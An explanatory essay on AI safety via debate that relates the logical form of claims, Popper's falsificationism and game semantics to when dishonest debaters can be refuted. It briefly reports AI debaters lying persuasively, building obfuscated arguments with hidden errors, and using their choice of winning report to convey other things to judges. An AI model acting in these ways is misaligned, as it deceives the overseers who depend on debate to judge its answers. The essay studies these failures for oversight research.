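# Falsification asymmetry and the logical form of claims in AI debate

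## The debate game and the parts of a refutation

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than their overseers. Two AI systems argue for their answers to a question before a judge, either a human or a weaker model, who could not settle the question alone. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that system.

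Debate depends on false answers losing, and whether they lose depends partly on the logical form of the claim in dispute. Suppose the claims "every key on this ring opens the door" and "some key in this city opens the door" are both false. A debater can refute the first by showing the judge one key from the ring that doesn't open the door. No single key refutes the second, so a debater who knows it is false may still have nothing short to show the judge.

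### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the simplest version of the game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, then a judge looks at the whole exchange and decides who won. The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so neither agent gains by letting the other's mistake pass. After training, the agents need only state their answers, without a debate.

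Their example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge feeling sure isn't enough to end it, because a judge might have felt sure after hearing "Bali" and then sure of the opposite after hearing about the passport.

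Some less obvious rules keep such debates short. An agent that abandons its line of argument loses, so Alice may not answer "Bali" with "wait, Hawaii". An agent also needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case, even if the opponent has made several arguments. In human competitive debating, by contrast, leaving a point unanswered hurts a speaker's case. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, the debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the same proposal, describes this path as a series of simpler and simpler factual disputes, ending in one that the judge can decide directly.

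Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it is, they hope that both agents will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. Their optimism comes partly from an analogy with complexity theory, in which a judge with modest computing power can settle far harder questions by watching two perfect debaters than by working alone.

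*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) combines the central claim with a rule that the judge automatically votes against any debater caught in a lie. If lies are also easier to refute than truths under optimal debate, an optimal debater never lies. Without that condition, the rule punishes only the lies that someone exposes. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives reason to doubt that the condition holds outside tidy domains. In a debate over restaurants or immigration policy, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras require the rules of the game to ensure that the honest strategy defeats any dishonest one, even one with unlimited computing power.

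The experimental evidence in the 2018 paper was modest. Two debating programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal, which they could not fake. Given six random nonzero pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater each declared a digit in advance and then took turns revealing six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. Irving and colleagues assigned these roles for the experiment; the proposal itself does not require anyone to defend a falsehood. Even complete success would concern only the judge's verdict, not what else the judge learns from the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes how a debater can win with a correct answer and still choose among its winning reports to convey other things to the judge.

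### What a denial asserts

A sorting program takes a list and returns the same items in order. Suppose Alice says that a certain program sorts every list correctly, and Bob disagrees. Bob is committed only to the claim that the program fails on at least one list, not that it fails often.

Alice's claim is universal because it attributes a property to everything in a domain, here all possible input lists. Bob's is existential because it attributes a property to at least one thing in the domain. Denying either kind of claim produces a claim of the other kind. In symbols, $\neg\forall x\,P(x)$ is equivalent to $\exists x\,\neg P(x)$, and $\neg\exists x\,P(x)$ to $\forall x\,\neg P(x)$. A mixed claim combines the two quantifiers, and denying it flips each one.

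| Claim | Its denial | What one instance can do |
|---|---|---|
| Universal: the program sorts every list correctly | Some list comes back wrong | One bad list refutes the claim |
| Existential: some list crashes the program | No list crashes the program | One crashing list proves the claim; one harmless list does nothing to refute it |
| Mixed: for every lock there is a key | Some lock has no key | One lock refutes the claim, but only if the judge accepts that no key opens it |

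Exchanging quantifiers also shows why some negative claims can be proved, despite the saying that nobody can prove a negative. UT Austin's *Is It Really Impossible to Prove a Negative?*, part of a university logic text, rewrites the negative claim that not all birds can fly as "there is a bird that cannot fly", which a baby emu is enough to prove. The claim that there is no life in the universe except on Earth is also negative, but it stays universal however one rewrites it, so proving it would take a search of the universe or an accurate enough model of it.

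An exercise from the same text, UT Austin's *Counterexamples*, illustrates a common mistake with existential claims. The task is to say what would falsify "some zamzows have tenockritus", where zamzows are an invented species and tenockritus is an invented ailment. Finding a healthy zamzow named Peapod doesn't falsify the claim. The correct answer is that Tiddlywinks is healthy *and is the only zamzow*. The second part of that answer is a universal claim about the whole species, so a debater would need more than the example of Tiddlywinks to establish it.

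The work that remains after a debater produces an instance against a mixed claim varies a good deal. The text considers the claim that for all rational numbers $x$ and $y$ there is a number $z$ equal to $x/y$. Setting $y = 0$ refutes it, because anyone who knows a little arithmetic can see that no $z$ works. A debater who points to a lock that no key opens refutes the claim that every lock has a key just as validly, but the judge may have to check a great many keys to confirm it.

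The vacation debate also has this structure. Asking for the best destination means asking for a place that no other place beats, which is an existential quantifier followed by a universal one. When Alice says "Alaska", she supplies the instance for the first quantifier and leaves a universal claim, that no other place beats Alaska, which a counterexample could refute. Bob offers "Bali" as a counterexample, and Alice disputes whether it is a genuine one with her remark about the passport.

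In the digit experiment, the honest debater won more often when the debaters had to declare their digits in advance. Irving and colleagues also tried a version without these declarations, in which the dishonest debater won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. The dishonest debater was then in effect claiming only that "it is some digit other than the true one", and the honest debater's win rate with six pixels fell from 88.9% to 74.4%.

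### Finding the bad list and checking it

Before anyone can refute Alice's claim that the sorting program's output is "correctly sorted", the debaters and the judge have to agree on what that means. KeY Project's *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct* (2017) gives a formal specification for one of Java's sorting routines with two main parts: the output is in order, and it is a permutation of the input, with nothing lost or added. Suppose Bob tells the judge to try the list 2, 2, 1. The judge runs the program and gets back 1, 2. The output is in order, but one of the 2s is missing, so Alice's claim is false. The judge can see this without knowing how the program works or trusting Bob.

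A witness is a short piece of evidence that settles a claim once a debater shows it. Bob's list is a witness of falsity. Against a universal claim, a single counterexample can be enough. The phrase "harder to lie than to refute a lie" conflates three things that happen to go together in this small case: whether a short witness of falsity exists, how much work it takes a debater to find one (the search effort), and how much work it takes the judge to confirm it (the checking effort).

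A rarer bug makes a failing list harder to find, but the judge still needs only one run to check it. There are $2^{320}$, or about $10^{96}$, lists of ten 32-bit integers, so Bob cannot try them all. If the program fails on a fraction $p$ of lists and Bob tries lists at random, he needs $1/p$ attempts on average. If the program drops repeated items, he will find a failure almost at once by trying lists of small numbers. If it fails on only one list in $10^{30}$, random trials are impractical, although Bob may find the bad list by reading the code. The difficulty of the search therefore depends on the searcher. This is one reason Irving and colleagues want debaters of roughly equal strength, because an agent that is too strong may tell lies that its opponent cannot refute.

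TimSort shows how much the two kinds of effort can differ. It is the default sorting algorithm in Java, Android and Python, and de Gouw and de Boer put the number of machines and cloud services using it well into the billions. Java's maintainers had already repaired one crash and marked the bug as fixed. In *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*, de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) then tried to prove the program correct, and their failed attempt revealed that it still crashed on certain inputs.

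TimSort finds stretches of the list that are already in order and records their lengths in a small array. The array's size is based on the rule that each recorded length must exceed the next one and the sum of the next two. Whenever a new stretch is added, a routine is supposed to restore this rule by merging stretches. De Gouw and colleagues give a counterexample with the lengths 120, 80, 25, 20, 30. The routine merges 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45, 30. It then checks only the last three lengths and stops because they satisfy the rule. The full array still breaks the rule, because 120 is less than the sum of 80 and 45.

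Those five numbers refute the claim that the routine always restores the rule, and anyone can check them by hand. They do not refute the claim that TimSort sorts every list. Breaking the rule does no harm on short lists because the array has spare room. The worst list of length 160 needs 5 places, and the program reserves 10. De Gouw and colleagues demonstrated a crash on a list of 67,108,864 elements, which needs 41 places when the program reserves 40.

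Such a list is too long for a debater to read aloud, but it can be described briefly. OpenJDK's public bug report, *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on worst case long arrays*, includes a small program that constructs the list, and a single command builds it, sorts it and produces the crash every time. The witness was therefore short enough to present and easy to check, although specialists had to attempt a formal proof to find it. Supporting the universal claim takes even more work. By de Gouw and de Boer's count, the proof that a repaired TimSort never crashes in this way took more than two million inference steps, and it did not cover the other parts of "correctly sorted", that the output is in order and is a permutation of the input.

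A counterexample can also be easy to check but infeasible to find. RSA-2048 is a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. The claim that it has no prime factors is false, and a single factor would refute it. *Debate update* uses this case to show how a dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument, one with an error that neither side can feasibly locate.

Sometimes a false claim has no short witness of falsity. If the sorting program is sound and Bob claims that some list crashes it, Alice can run a million lists without a crash and still not refute him. The rules of a debate can also prevent a debater from showing a witness that exists. In the digit experiment, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, which Irving and colleagues suspect was a side effect of letting debaters reveal only nonzero pixels. An honest debater could have shown that a digit was not an 8 by revealing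 a black spot where an 8 would be white, but the game did not allow this.

A judge may be unable to check a claim even when it says exactly where an error is. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never seen. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Her claim is short and may be right, but the judge cannot understand the lemma. The debate has to continue until the dispute comes down to one inference simple enough to check by its form alone. Irving and colleagues again leave it to experiment whether human judges can manage this.

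A well-chosen challenge can spare the judge that work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dispute in which one debater claims to be able to reverse the one-way function on which Bitcoin relies, by a method called "centriphylation". A theoretical objection does not persuade a judge who does not know the word, so the opponent supplies a file of inputs and predicts that the algorithm will fail on at least one of them or take more than an hour. The judge has the code run and it fails, so the judge does not need to learn what centriphylation is.

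Even an easy check helps a judge only if the judge performs it correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes in its guarantees one bound on how often a check passes a false claim and another on how often the human performs the check wrongly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested AI judges on proposed answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. A critic could point to, for example, an input on which the code fails. Debate improved the judges' verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, judges verified far less once a critic had spoken, and weighed the critic's objection as testimony instead of testing it. The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the experiment does not show how much a more diligent judge would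 have gained.

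## Popper on why laws can be refuted but not verified

Karl Popper based his theory of science on the difference between refuting an "all" claim and refuting a "some" claim. A law of nature covers endlessly many cases and scientists observe only a few of them, so observation never proves the law. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the English version of a 1934 book, Popper (1959) accepted this and argued that science can do without proof of its laws because observation can still refute them.

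### Black ravens and white ones

The law "all ravens are black" predicts nothing until someone adds that a particular bird is a raven. Together the two statements entail that the bird is black. If the bird is a raven and turns out to be white, the law is false. The inference is modus tollens: if $p$ follows from $t$, and $p$ is false, then $t$ is false. Writing $R$ for "is a raven", $B$ for "is black" and $\vdash$ for "entails",

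$$R(a)\wedge\neg B(a)\;\vdash\;\neg\forall x\,(R(x)\to B(x)).$$

Black ravens do not license the opposite inference, however many of them people observe:

$$R(a_1)\wedge B(a_1),\;\dots,\;R(a_n)\wedge B(a_n)\;\nvdash\;\forall x\,(R(x)\to B(x)).$$

The next raven may be white.

One white raven proves the existential claim "there are white ravens", but no number of black ravens refutes it. Popper concludes that observation can only refute laws and only verify existential claims. He illustrates this by restating laws as prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine", which one working machine would refute.

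Popper classes bare existential claims as non-empirical because no observation can contradict them. He considers the objection that chemistry contains some, such as the claim that an element with atomic number 72 exists. He answers that chemists searched for this element (hafnium) in vain until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties. The bare claim that it existed gave them too little to test. They learned what to look for from Bohr's theory, which consisted of universal statements.

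Popper says that the logic of universal and existential claims is symmetrical. "All ravens are black" and "some raven is not black" are negations of each other, so whatever refutes one proves the other. The asymmetry appears only because science tests its claims against singular statements, which report particular facts such as the colour of one bird. If scientists could directly observe that no raven anywhere is white, "there are white ravens" would be as easy to refute as any law.

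A claim can also be falsifiable without being false. Popper (1983), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, calls falsifiability "a purely logical affair". At least one possible observation statement must conflict with the claim, but that statement need not be true. The claim that a flawless sorting program sorts every list is falsifiable in this sense, although there is no list the program fails to sort. A debater who knows only that a claim is falsifiable therefore doesn't know whether a counterexample exists, or how much work it would take to find one.

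### Endless domains and finite lists

Two of Popper's examples look alike on the page. One is that no harmonic oscillator (a system that swings about a resting point, like a weight on a spring) ever has less than a certain minimum energy. The other is that no human being now living on the earth is taller than a certain height, say eight feet. The claim about oscillators covers every place and time, with no limit on the number of cases, and he calls it strictly universal. The claim about heights covers a finite list of people, and given enough time someone could measure them all. He calls it numerically universal and counts it among the singular statements, since it only abbreviates a long conjunction:

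$$P(a_1)\wedge P(a_2)\wedge\dots\wedge P(a_n).$$

An existential claim about a finite list abbreviates a disjunction, $P(a_1)\vee P(a_2)\vee\dots\vee P(a_n)$, and showing that every member fails refutes it. "Some key on this ring opens the door" is false if each key has failed to open it. So on a finite list, observation can in principle prove or refute both universal and existential claims. But refuting them can take different amounts of work. On a ring of ten keys, one failure refutes "every key opens the door", while all ten must fail to refute "some key opens the door".

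In *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), J. W. N. Watkins, a follower of Popper at the London School of Economics, imagined that a mermaid exists within a certain region. An observer who explores the whole region will see her with probability 1. If the region grows until he can explore only a random tenth of it, the probability falls to 0.1. If the region has no boundary, the claim that she exists gives him no reason to expect to see her, so not seeing her cannot count against the claim.

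A claim that something exists can also be bounded by the effort needed to find it. Watkins imagines a man who looks for a cure for a disease without success. If he gives up after three years of hard research, he has in effect refuted the hypothesis that such research would find a cure, but not the hypothesis that a cure exists. A debater can set the same kind of limit on an opponent's claim that a program contains a bug by asking how long a competent search should take to find it.

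### The metal and the acid

Claims that mix "all" and "some" are harder for Popper's account to handle. *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* (Mongin, 1986) gives the example that for every metal there exists some acid that will dissolve it. Gold is a counterexample only if no acid dissolves it, which is itself a universal claim that no list of failed experiments can prove. This also causes errors in practice. Neither nitric acid nor hydrochloric acid dissolves gold alone, but a mixture of the two does, so a chemist who tried the acids one at a time would have wrongly reported gold as a counterexample.

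Watkins called claims of this kind "all-and-some" statements. His main example was "every substance has a solvent", which the philosopher Carl Hempel had used to argue that Popper's criterion shut out perfectly good hypotheses. Watkins pointed out that the statement is compatible with "gold has never been observed to dissolve" and conflicts only with "gold is insoluble", which goes beyond any observation. Considering one solvent at a time doesn't help, since a lump of sugar that fails to dissolve in one glass of water does not show that sugar is insoluble in water. Nor can anyone verify the statement, because that would mean finding a solvent for every substance there is. He arranged the possibilities in a series, to which the examples here are fitted:

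| Kind of claim | Example | Can observation prove it? | Can observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential, within a region small enough to search | There is a mermaid in this pond | Yes | Yes |
| Universal, unbounded | All ravens are black | No | Yes |
| Existential, unbounded | There are white ravens | Yes | No |
| Mixed, unbounded | Every substance has a solvent | No | No |

Watkins accepted that mixed claims have meaning. The claim that every substance has a solvent, for example, rules out gold being insoluble, but nobody could observe that gold is insoluble. He compared such claims to the statement that a house is haunted. Strange noises seem to support it, but a quiet night doesn't refute it, since ghosts are often invisible. He defended Popper by agreeing that these claims are unfalsifiable and denying that they are empirical. Hempel, in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability*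 (1958), replied that he found the arguments stimulating but not a sound basis for that conclusion.

Popper added in a later note that a mixed claim escapes refutation only if its "there is" has no bound, a qualification both sides of this dispute needed. "Every toss that lands heads is followed at some point by tails" survives any finite run of heads, but if "at some point" is changed to "immediately", two heads in a row refute it. Watkins drew a similar line between "everybody has a mother", where an investigator knows how to trace the person, and "everybody has a soul-mate somewhere", where the investigator has no directions to follow.

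Even with the qualification, the rule has exceptions. Mongin discusses an example from the economist Herbert Simon: there is some constant $k$ such that $y = kx$ in every observation. The possible values of $k$ are unlimited, yet two observations can refute the claim. If $y$ is 2 when $x$ is 1, then $k$ must be 2; if $y$ is 5 when $x$ is 2, then $k$ must be 2.5. Mongin's own counterexample to Watkins comes from economics: for every consumer there is a function $V$ that gives higher numbers to the goods the consumer prefers. Suppose a consumer strictly prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas at least as highly as cherries, and rates cherries at least as highly as apples. Then any such function would have to satisfy

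$$V(\text{apples})>V(\text{bananas})\ge V(\text{cherries})\ge V(\text{apples}),$$

which is impossible.

The contradiction rules out all the functions at once, so nobody has to try them one by one. Mongin suggests that Watkins's rule may still hold when the quantifiers range over individual things, such as metals and acids, rather than functions. The example is encouraging for a debater because it shows that an existential claim with infinitely many candidates can have a short witness of falsity if one argument rules out every candidate.

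### What surviving a test is worth

Observation cannot prove a law, but Popper holds that it can *corroborate* one. A theory is corroborated to the extent that it has withstood severe tests, meaning sincere attempts to refute it that had a real chance of succeeding. The number of favourable cases matters much less. Popper judges the physicist Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron to be better corroborated than the hypothesis that all crows are black, even though people have seen a great many black crows and far fewer experiments bear on Millikan's value. A precise number is easy to contradict, so measuring the charge is a more severe test than observing another crow.

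Watkins used the example of a man who keeps swans to explain why favourable cases give a law so little support. To test whether all swans are white, one should ask him whether he has ever seen a swan that wasn't white, not how many white ones he has seen, because he may have seen hundreds of thousands of white swans and one black one. Counting instances also leads to absurd results. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white shoe is a favourable instance of the claim about ravens. In a debate about a sorting program, Alice can produce as many correctly sorted lists as the judge is willing to check. One list with repeated items, chosen because programs often mishandle them, tests her claim more severely than thousands of easy lists.

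Popper insists that corroboration neither proves a theory nor makes it probable. One reason is that anyone who calls a theory probable makes a further claim about the world, which goes beyond the observations just as the theory does and needs its own support. If that claim is also only probable, saying so is another claim that needs support, and the regress continues. His other reason is that scientists value theories that rule out a great deal, and the more a theory rules out, the less probable it is before anyone tests it. A palmist's prediction is very likely to come true because it is vague, so its success doesn't improve anyone's opinion of palmistry.

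Popper himself raises the objection that "this theory is well corroborated" is also a judgement about a theory, and so starts the same regress. He replies that the judgement reports that the accepted observations do not contradict the theory, given how severe the tests were up to a stated date. This report follows logically from the theory and those observations, so it is not a hypothesis and needs no further principle to support it.

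The reply stops the regress, but only by making corroboration a record of the past. An engineer choosing between two materials wants to know how they will behave next year, and a record of past tests is no guide to that unless the future resembles the past. Popper comes close to this difficulty when he discusses the observation that well-confirmed regularities, such as the sunrise, have never suddenly broken down. He sees some merit in this and shares the faith that the world contains regularities, adding that without it "practical action is hardly conceivable". But he regards this faith as metaphysical and declines to argue for or against it. This position is consistent, though it leaves the engineer with no reason to rely on the better-tested material.

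### Applying this to debate

Many claims in a debate are about finite domains, where Popper's central negative result, that laws cannot be verified, does not apply. "This program sorts every list of ten 32-bit integers correctly" is only numerically universal, and Popper allows that observation may establish such claims. Checking all of the roughly $10^{96}$ lists is infeasible, but checking every key on a ring of ten is easy. Popper's distinction between finite and endless domains does not separate these two cases, since both are finite. The difference that matters in a debate is whether anyone can feasibly check every case.

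Claims about programs and mathematics also differ from laws of nature because they can be proved without observation, whereas Popper was writing about factual claims that rest on it. A mathematician can prove that every natural number has a successor without inspecting them all, and de Gouw and colleagues proved that a repaired TimSort never overruns its array. If the judge accepts that proof, it refutes the claim that some list makes the repaired program overrun its array. Popper's remark about symmetry is useful here, because an existential claim is hard to refute only when the judge can check nothing but single instances. A judge who can follow a proof, or trust a program that checks proofs, can also reject an existential claim by proof. For other claims about large domains, Popper's asymmetry remains as a difference in how much checking it takes to verify a claim and to refute it.

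Popper wrote that we should try as hard as we can to overthrow our own solutions, and that few people do, though "other people, fortunately, will supply the criticism for us". Debate relies on such critics and rewards them, since each debater wins by defeating the other. This fits Popper's account well, because a claim gains nothing from surviving tests that nobody tried to make hard. But if the opponent lacks the skill or computing time to find a rare bug, its failure to find one is a weak test, however strong its incentive to win.

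The reward also gives debaters a reason to present false counterexamples. Science has a safeguard against this that carries over to debate with little change. Popper required an effect that others could reproduce, rather than a single unrepeatable observation, to overthrow a theory. Watkins called this "a trustworthy recipe for reproducing counter-evidence". OpenJDK's short program for crashing TimSort is such a recipe, and a judge who runs it doesn't need to trust the debater who supplied it.

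Popper's account helps least with the verdict, because scientists can hold an unrefuted theory provisionally for as long as they like, but a judge has to name a winner when the debate ends. Suppose Alice claims that no list crashes the program, Bob claims that some list does, and Bob has found none. In Popper's terms, Alice's claim may be well corroborated, but Bob's cannot be if he names no list and sets no limit on the search, because no run of the program could then count against it. A judge who always preferred the corroborated claim would give Alice every debate like this one, even when there is a list that crashes the program and Bob missed it.

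How often that would be a mistake depends on how good the search was. Take Watkins's mermaid again, and suppose that the judge begins by thinking it equally likely that the region contains one mermaid or none. If Bob explores a random tenth of the region and sees nothing, the probability that she exists falls only from 50% to about 47%:

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5}\approx 0.47.$$

If he explores nine tenths and sees nothing, the probability falls to about 9%. The calculation uses the thoroughness of the search, which Popper's idea of a severe test already takes into account. It also needs a starting probability, which his theory of corroboration does not provide.

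## Which debater has to produce the example

In the dispute over the crashing list, Bob had to search for the list because he claimed that one exists. Logicians have exact rules for assigning this work. They treat a sentence as a game between a defender and an attacker, and the rules determine which player has to name an object at each point.

### Quantifiers as moves in a game

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave rules of this kind for sentences built from "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* explains that the attacker chooses the object when a sentence begins with "every", and the defender chooses it when the sentence begins with "some". Play then continues with the claim about that object. For "A and B", the attacker picks which half the defender has to defend, because Hintikka treated "A and B" as the claim that every sentence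 in a short list holds. For "A or B", the defender picks. For "not A", the players swap roles and play the game for A. Play ends at a plain statement about particular objects, such as "this list comes back unsorted", and the defender wins if it is true. In an 1898 lecture, the American logician C. S. Peirce had already explained "every" and "some" by who chooses the object.

A strategy specifies a player's reply to every possible move by the other player, and a winning strategy wins whatever the other player does. A sentence is true exactly when its defender has a winning strategy. These games always end after a limited number of moves, and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo knew by 1913 that one player in any such game must have a winning strategy. So if the defender has none, the attacker has one, and the sentence is false.

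Because of the rule for "not", rewording a claim does not change which debater has to produce the example. If Alice says "every list comes back sorted", Bob attacks by choosing a list. If she instead says "it is not the case that some list comes back unsorted", the players swap roles, so Bob defends "some list comes back unsorted" and again has to choose the list.

Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz reached the same division of labour in their work on dialogues, in which a proponent states a thesis and an opponent challenges it. Each form of statement has its own challenge and its own defence, as in these rules from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022):

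| Statement | What the challenger does | What the defender does |
|---|---|---|
| Every $x$ has property $P$ | Names an object $a$ | States that $a$ has $P$ |
| Some $x$ has property $P$ | Asks for an example | Names an object $a$ and states that it has $P$ |
| A and B | Picks one of the two | States the one picked |
| A or B | Asks which | Picks one and states it |
| If A, then B | States A | States B |
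| Not A | States A | Has no defence, but may challenge A |

Lorenzen called every challenge an attack, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that some look more like help, because an examiner who picks one half of "A and B" spares the student from proving the other half. Bob similarly helps Alice when he names one list out of $10^{96}$, because she then has to defend the program only on that list.

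Hintikka's game ends with a fact that someone can look up. In Lorenzen's, the proponent may state a basic fact only after the opponent has stated it, so if the proponent can always win, the thesis is true by its form alone. Debate is closer to Hintikka's game because the judge checks something at the end. But unlike the players in Hintikka's game, two AI systems in a debate have a reason to oppose each other, since training rewards only the winner. Hintikka pictured the defender as a person searching for an object and the attacker as a hostile Nature. According to the encyclopedia, this story is unconvincing because Nature's motives are irrelevant.

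### A refutation made of replies

Suppose a building has three locks and three keys. Key A opens locks 1 and 2, key B opens locks 2 and 3, and key C opens locks 1 and 3. Alice claims that some key opens every lock, which is false. The game goes like this:

1. The claim begins with "some", so Alice has to name a key. She names key A.
2. The claim is now "key A opens every lock", so Bob has to name a lock. He names lock 3.
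3. The judge tries key A in lock 3. It doesn't turn, and Bob wins.

A full refutation of Alice's claim needs a reply to every key she could have named: lock 3 for key A, lock 1 for key B, and lock 2 for key C. Lock 3 alone is not enough, because keys B and C both open it. This set of replies is a Skolem function, which gives the object to choose in reply to each earlier choice.

The order of the quantifiers matters. In the same building, it is true that every lock has some key that opens it. Bob now has to name a lock before Alice names a key, so she can answer lock 1 or 2 with key A and lock 3 with key B.

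A refutation can be short even if it needs a different reply for each of infinitely many cases. Suppose Alice claims that the sorting program finishes every list within some fixed number of steps. A list that takes a million steps refutes only the limits below a million. But Bob has a rule that refutes every limit. If Alice names $N$ steps, he names a list of $N+1$ items, which takes more than $N$ steps because the program has to read every item and reads at most one per step. A judge who sees only one round learns just that one particular limit was too low, but a judge who understands the rule can reject Alice's claim outright.

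This difference between a strategy and a single play matters in debate because the judge normally sees only one play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the danger with the thesis "$p$, and if $p$ then $p$". The proponent can defend the second half and win if the opponent asks for it, but has no defence and loses if the opponent asks for $p$. The thesis is not a logical truth, so the proponent wins only if the opponent chooses badly. A debater with a true claim can also lose, for example by naming the wrong key when another would have worked.

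### The sorting program in four cases

The burden of production is the duty to put forward an example or a specific flaw, on pain of losing. For the sorting program, the example in question is a list that comes back wrong. The program may be correct or faulty, and the honest debater may speak first or second, which gives four cases:

| The program is | The honest debater speaks | The opening claim | Who has to name a failing list | Is there one to name? |
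|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | First | Every list comes back sorted | The dishonest debater | No |
| Correct | Second | Some list comes back wrong | The dishonest debater | No |
| Faulty | First | Some list comes back wrong | The honest debater | Yes |
| Faulty | Second | Every list comes back sorted | The honest debater | Yes |

In all four cases, the debater who says that a failing list exists has to produce it, regardless of the speaking order or whether the question is "Is the program correct?" or "Does the program have a bug?" If the program is correct, the dishonest debater can't produce a failing list because none exists, so a judge who tests every proposed list will never see the program fail. If the program has a bug, a failing list does exist, but the honest debater may not have enough computing power to find it, in which case the dishonest debater doesn't have to do anything.

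Speaking order can still matter for other reasons. In the digit experiment of Irving and colleagues, with six pixels and no declared digits, the honest debater won 81.5% of games when the dishonest one moved first, but 67.4% when it moved first itself. The second player could adapt to what the first had revealed. When both debaters committed to a digit in advance, the figures were 90.4% and 87.4%, so most of the gap disappeared. Proposed remedies for any remaining advantage are simultaneous statements, a second debate with the order reversed, and a points handicap like the one Go players give to the second player.

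The rules of Hintikka's game are also stricter than a judge has to be. More than eight million people live in London, and nobody has as many as a million hairs on their head, so at least two Londoners have the same number of hairs. In Hintikka's game, the defender of that claim would have to name the two people. A judge in a debate can instead accept the counting argument, which proves the claim without naming anyone. The burden of production therefore requires a debater to name the object only when they have no other short evidence that it exists.

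### Each added move adds a quantifier

In the vacation debate, two moves are enough to find the best of thousands of destinations if the judge can correctly rank any two. Alice names a destination, and Bob names a better one if he can. Bob has a winning reply to anything less than the best, so Alice's only safe opening is the best destination. The judge compares only one pair. In amplification, a related method in which a person breaks a question into smaller ones for an AI system to answer, the number of levels would grow with the logarithm of the number of destinations.

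In the actual example, the judge cannot rank the pair correctly. Bob would win after two moves, so Alice needs a third to raise the passport problem, and Bob needs a fourth to answer it with the expedited service. If $H$ stands for the judge's final decision on the question $q$, the four moves amount to

$$\exists x\,\forall y\,\exists z\,\forall w\;H(q,x,y,z,w),$$

where $x$ is Alice's destination, $y$ is Bob's alternative, $z$ is Alice's objection to it and $w$ is Bob's answer. Alice's opening wins if she has a good objection to every alternative, one that survives every answer Bob could give. At each turn, the debater who would lose if the debate stopped there has to produce something new.

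Alice could instead claim that the two places are too different for anyone to rank with confidence. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward such an admission of uncertainty only if Alice can defend it. Bob would refute it by naming an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks no advantage of Alaska offsets, so he would again have to produce the example.

Complexity theory measures how much this alternation adds to the judge's power. Let the judge be an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without debaters, the judge can decide the problems in the class P. If Alice may offer one witness, the judge can decide the problems in NP, whose "yes" answers have short witnesses that are easy to check. Each further move adds a quantifier:

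| Moves | Formula that the debate evaluates | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $H(q)$ | P |
| 1 | $\exists x\,H(q,x)$ | NP |
| 2 | $\exists x\,\forall y\,H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ |
| $n$, a fixed number | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\cdots H(q,x_0,\dots,x_{n-1})$ | $\Sigma_n\mathrm{P}$ |
| Polynomially many | The same, with $n$ growing with the question | PSPACE |

The classes with a fixed number of moves make up the polynomial hierarchy. If the formula begins with "every", Bob moves first, and the claims that need only that one move form the class coNP. "The program sorts every list of this length correctly" is such a claim, since Bob's one move is to name a list. Most researchers believe that the levels of the hierarchy are all different, but nobody has proved it.

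PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. Irving and colleagues prove that debate can decide all of these problems, using a textbook theorem that turns any PSPACE problem into an alternating formula of the kind in the last row. Behind that theorem is a simple idea. Suppose a computation runs for $2^m$ steps and Alice claims that it ends in "yes". The judge cannot follow it all, so Alice states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point. Bob picks the half that he says is wrong, Alice states the contents at the middle of that half, and they continue. Writing $R_m(a,b)$ for "the computation goes from memory state $a$ to state $b$ in $2^m$ steps", the rule for one round is

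$$R_m(a,b)\iff\exists c\,\bigl(R_{m-1}(a,c)\wedge R_{m-1}(c,b)\bigr).$$

The "there exists" requires Alice to produce the midpoint $c$, and the "and" lets Bob choose a half. If her original claim is true, she can give the true midpoint every time, and every step is correct. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she gives, and Bob can pick it. After $m$ rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it. A computation of $2^{100}$ steps (more than $10^{30}$) therefore takes 100 rounds.

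Debate of this kind cannot go beyond PSPACE. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Writeup* that a computer can work out who should win by trying every possible debate in turn and backtracking, using only as much memory as one transcript.

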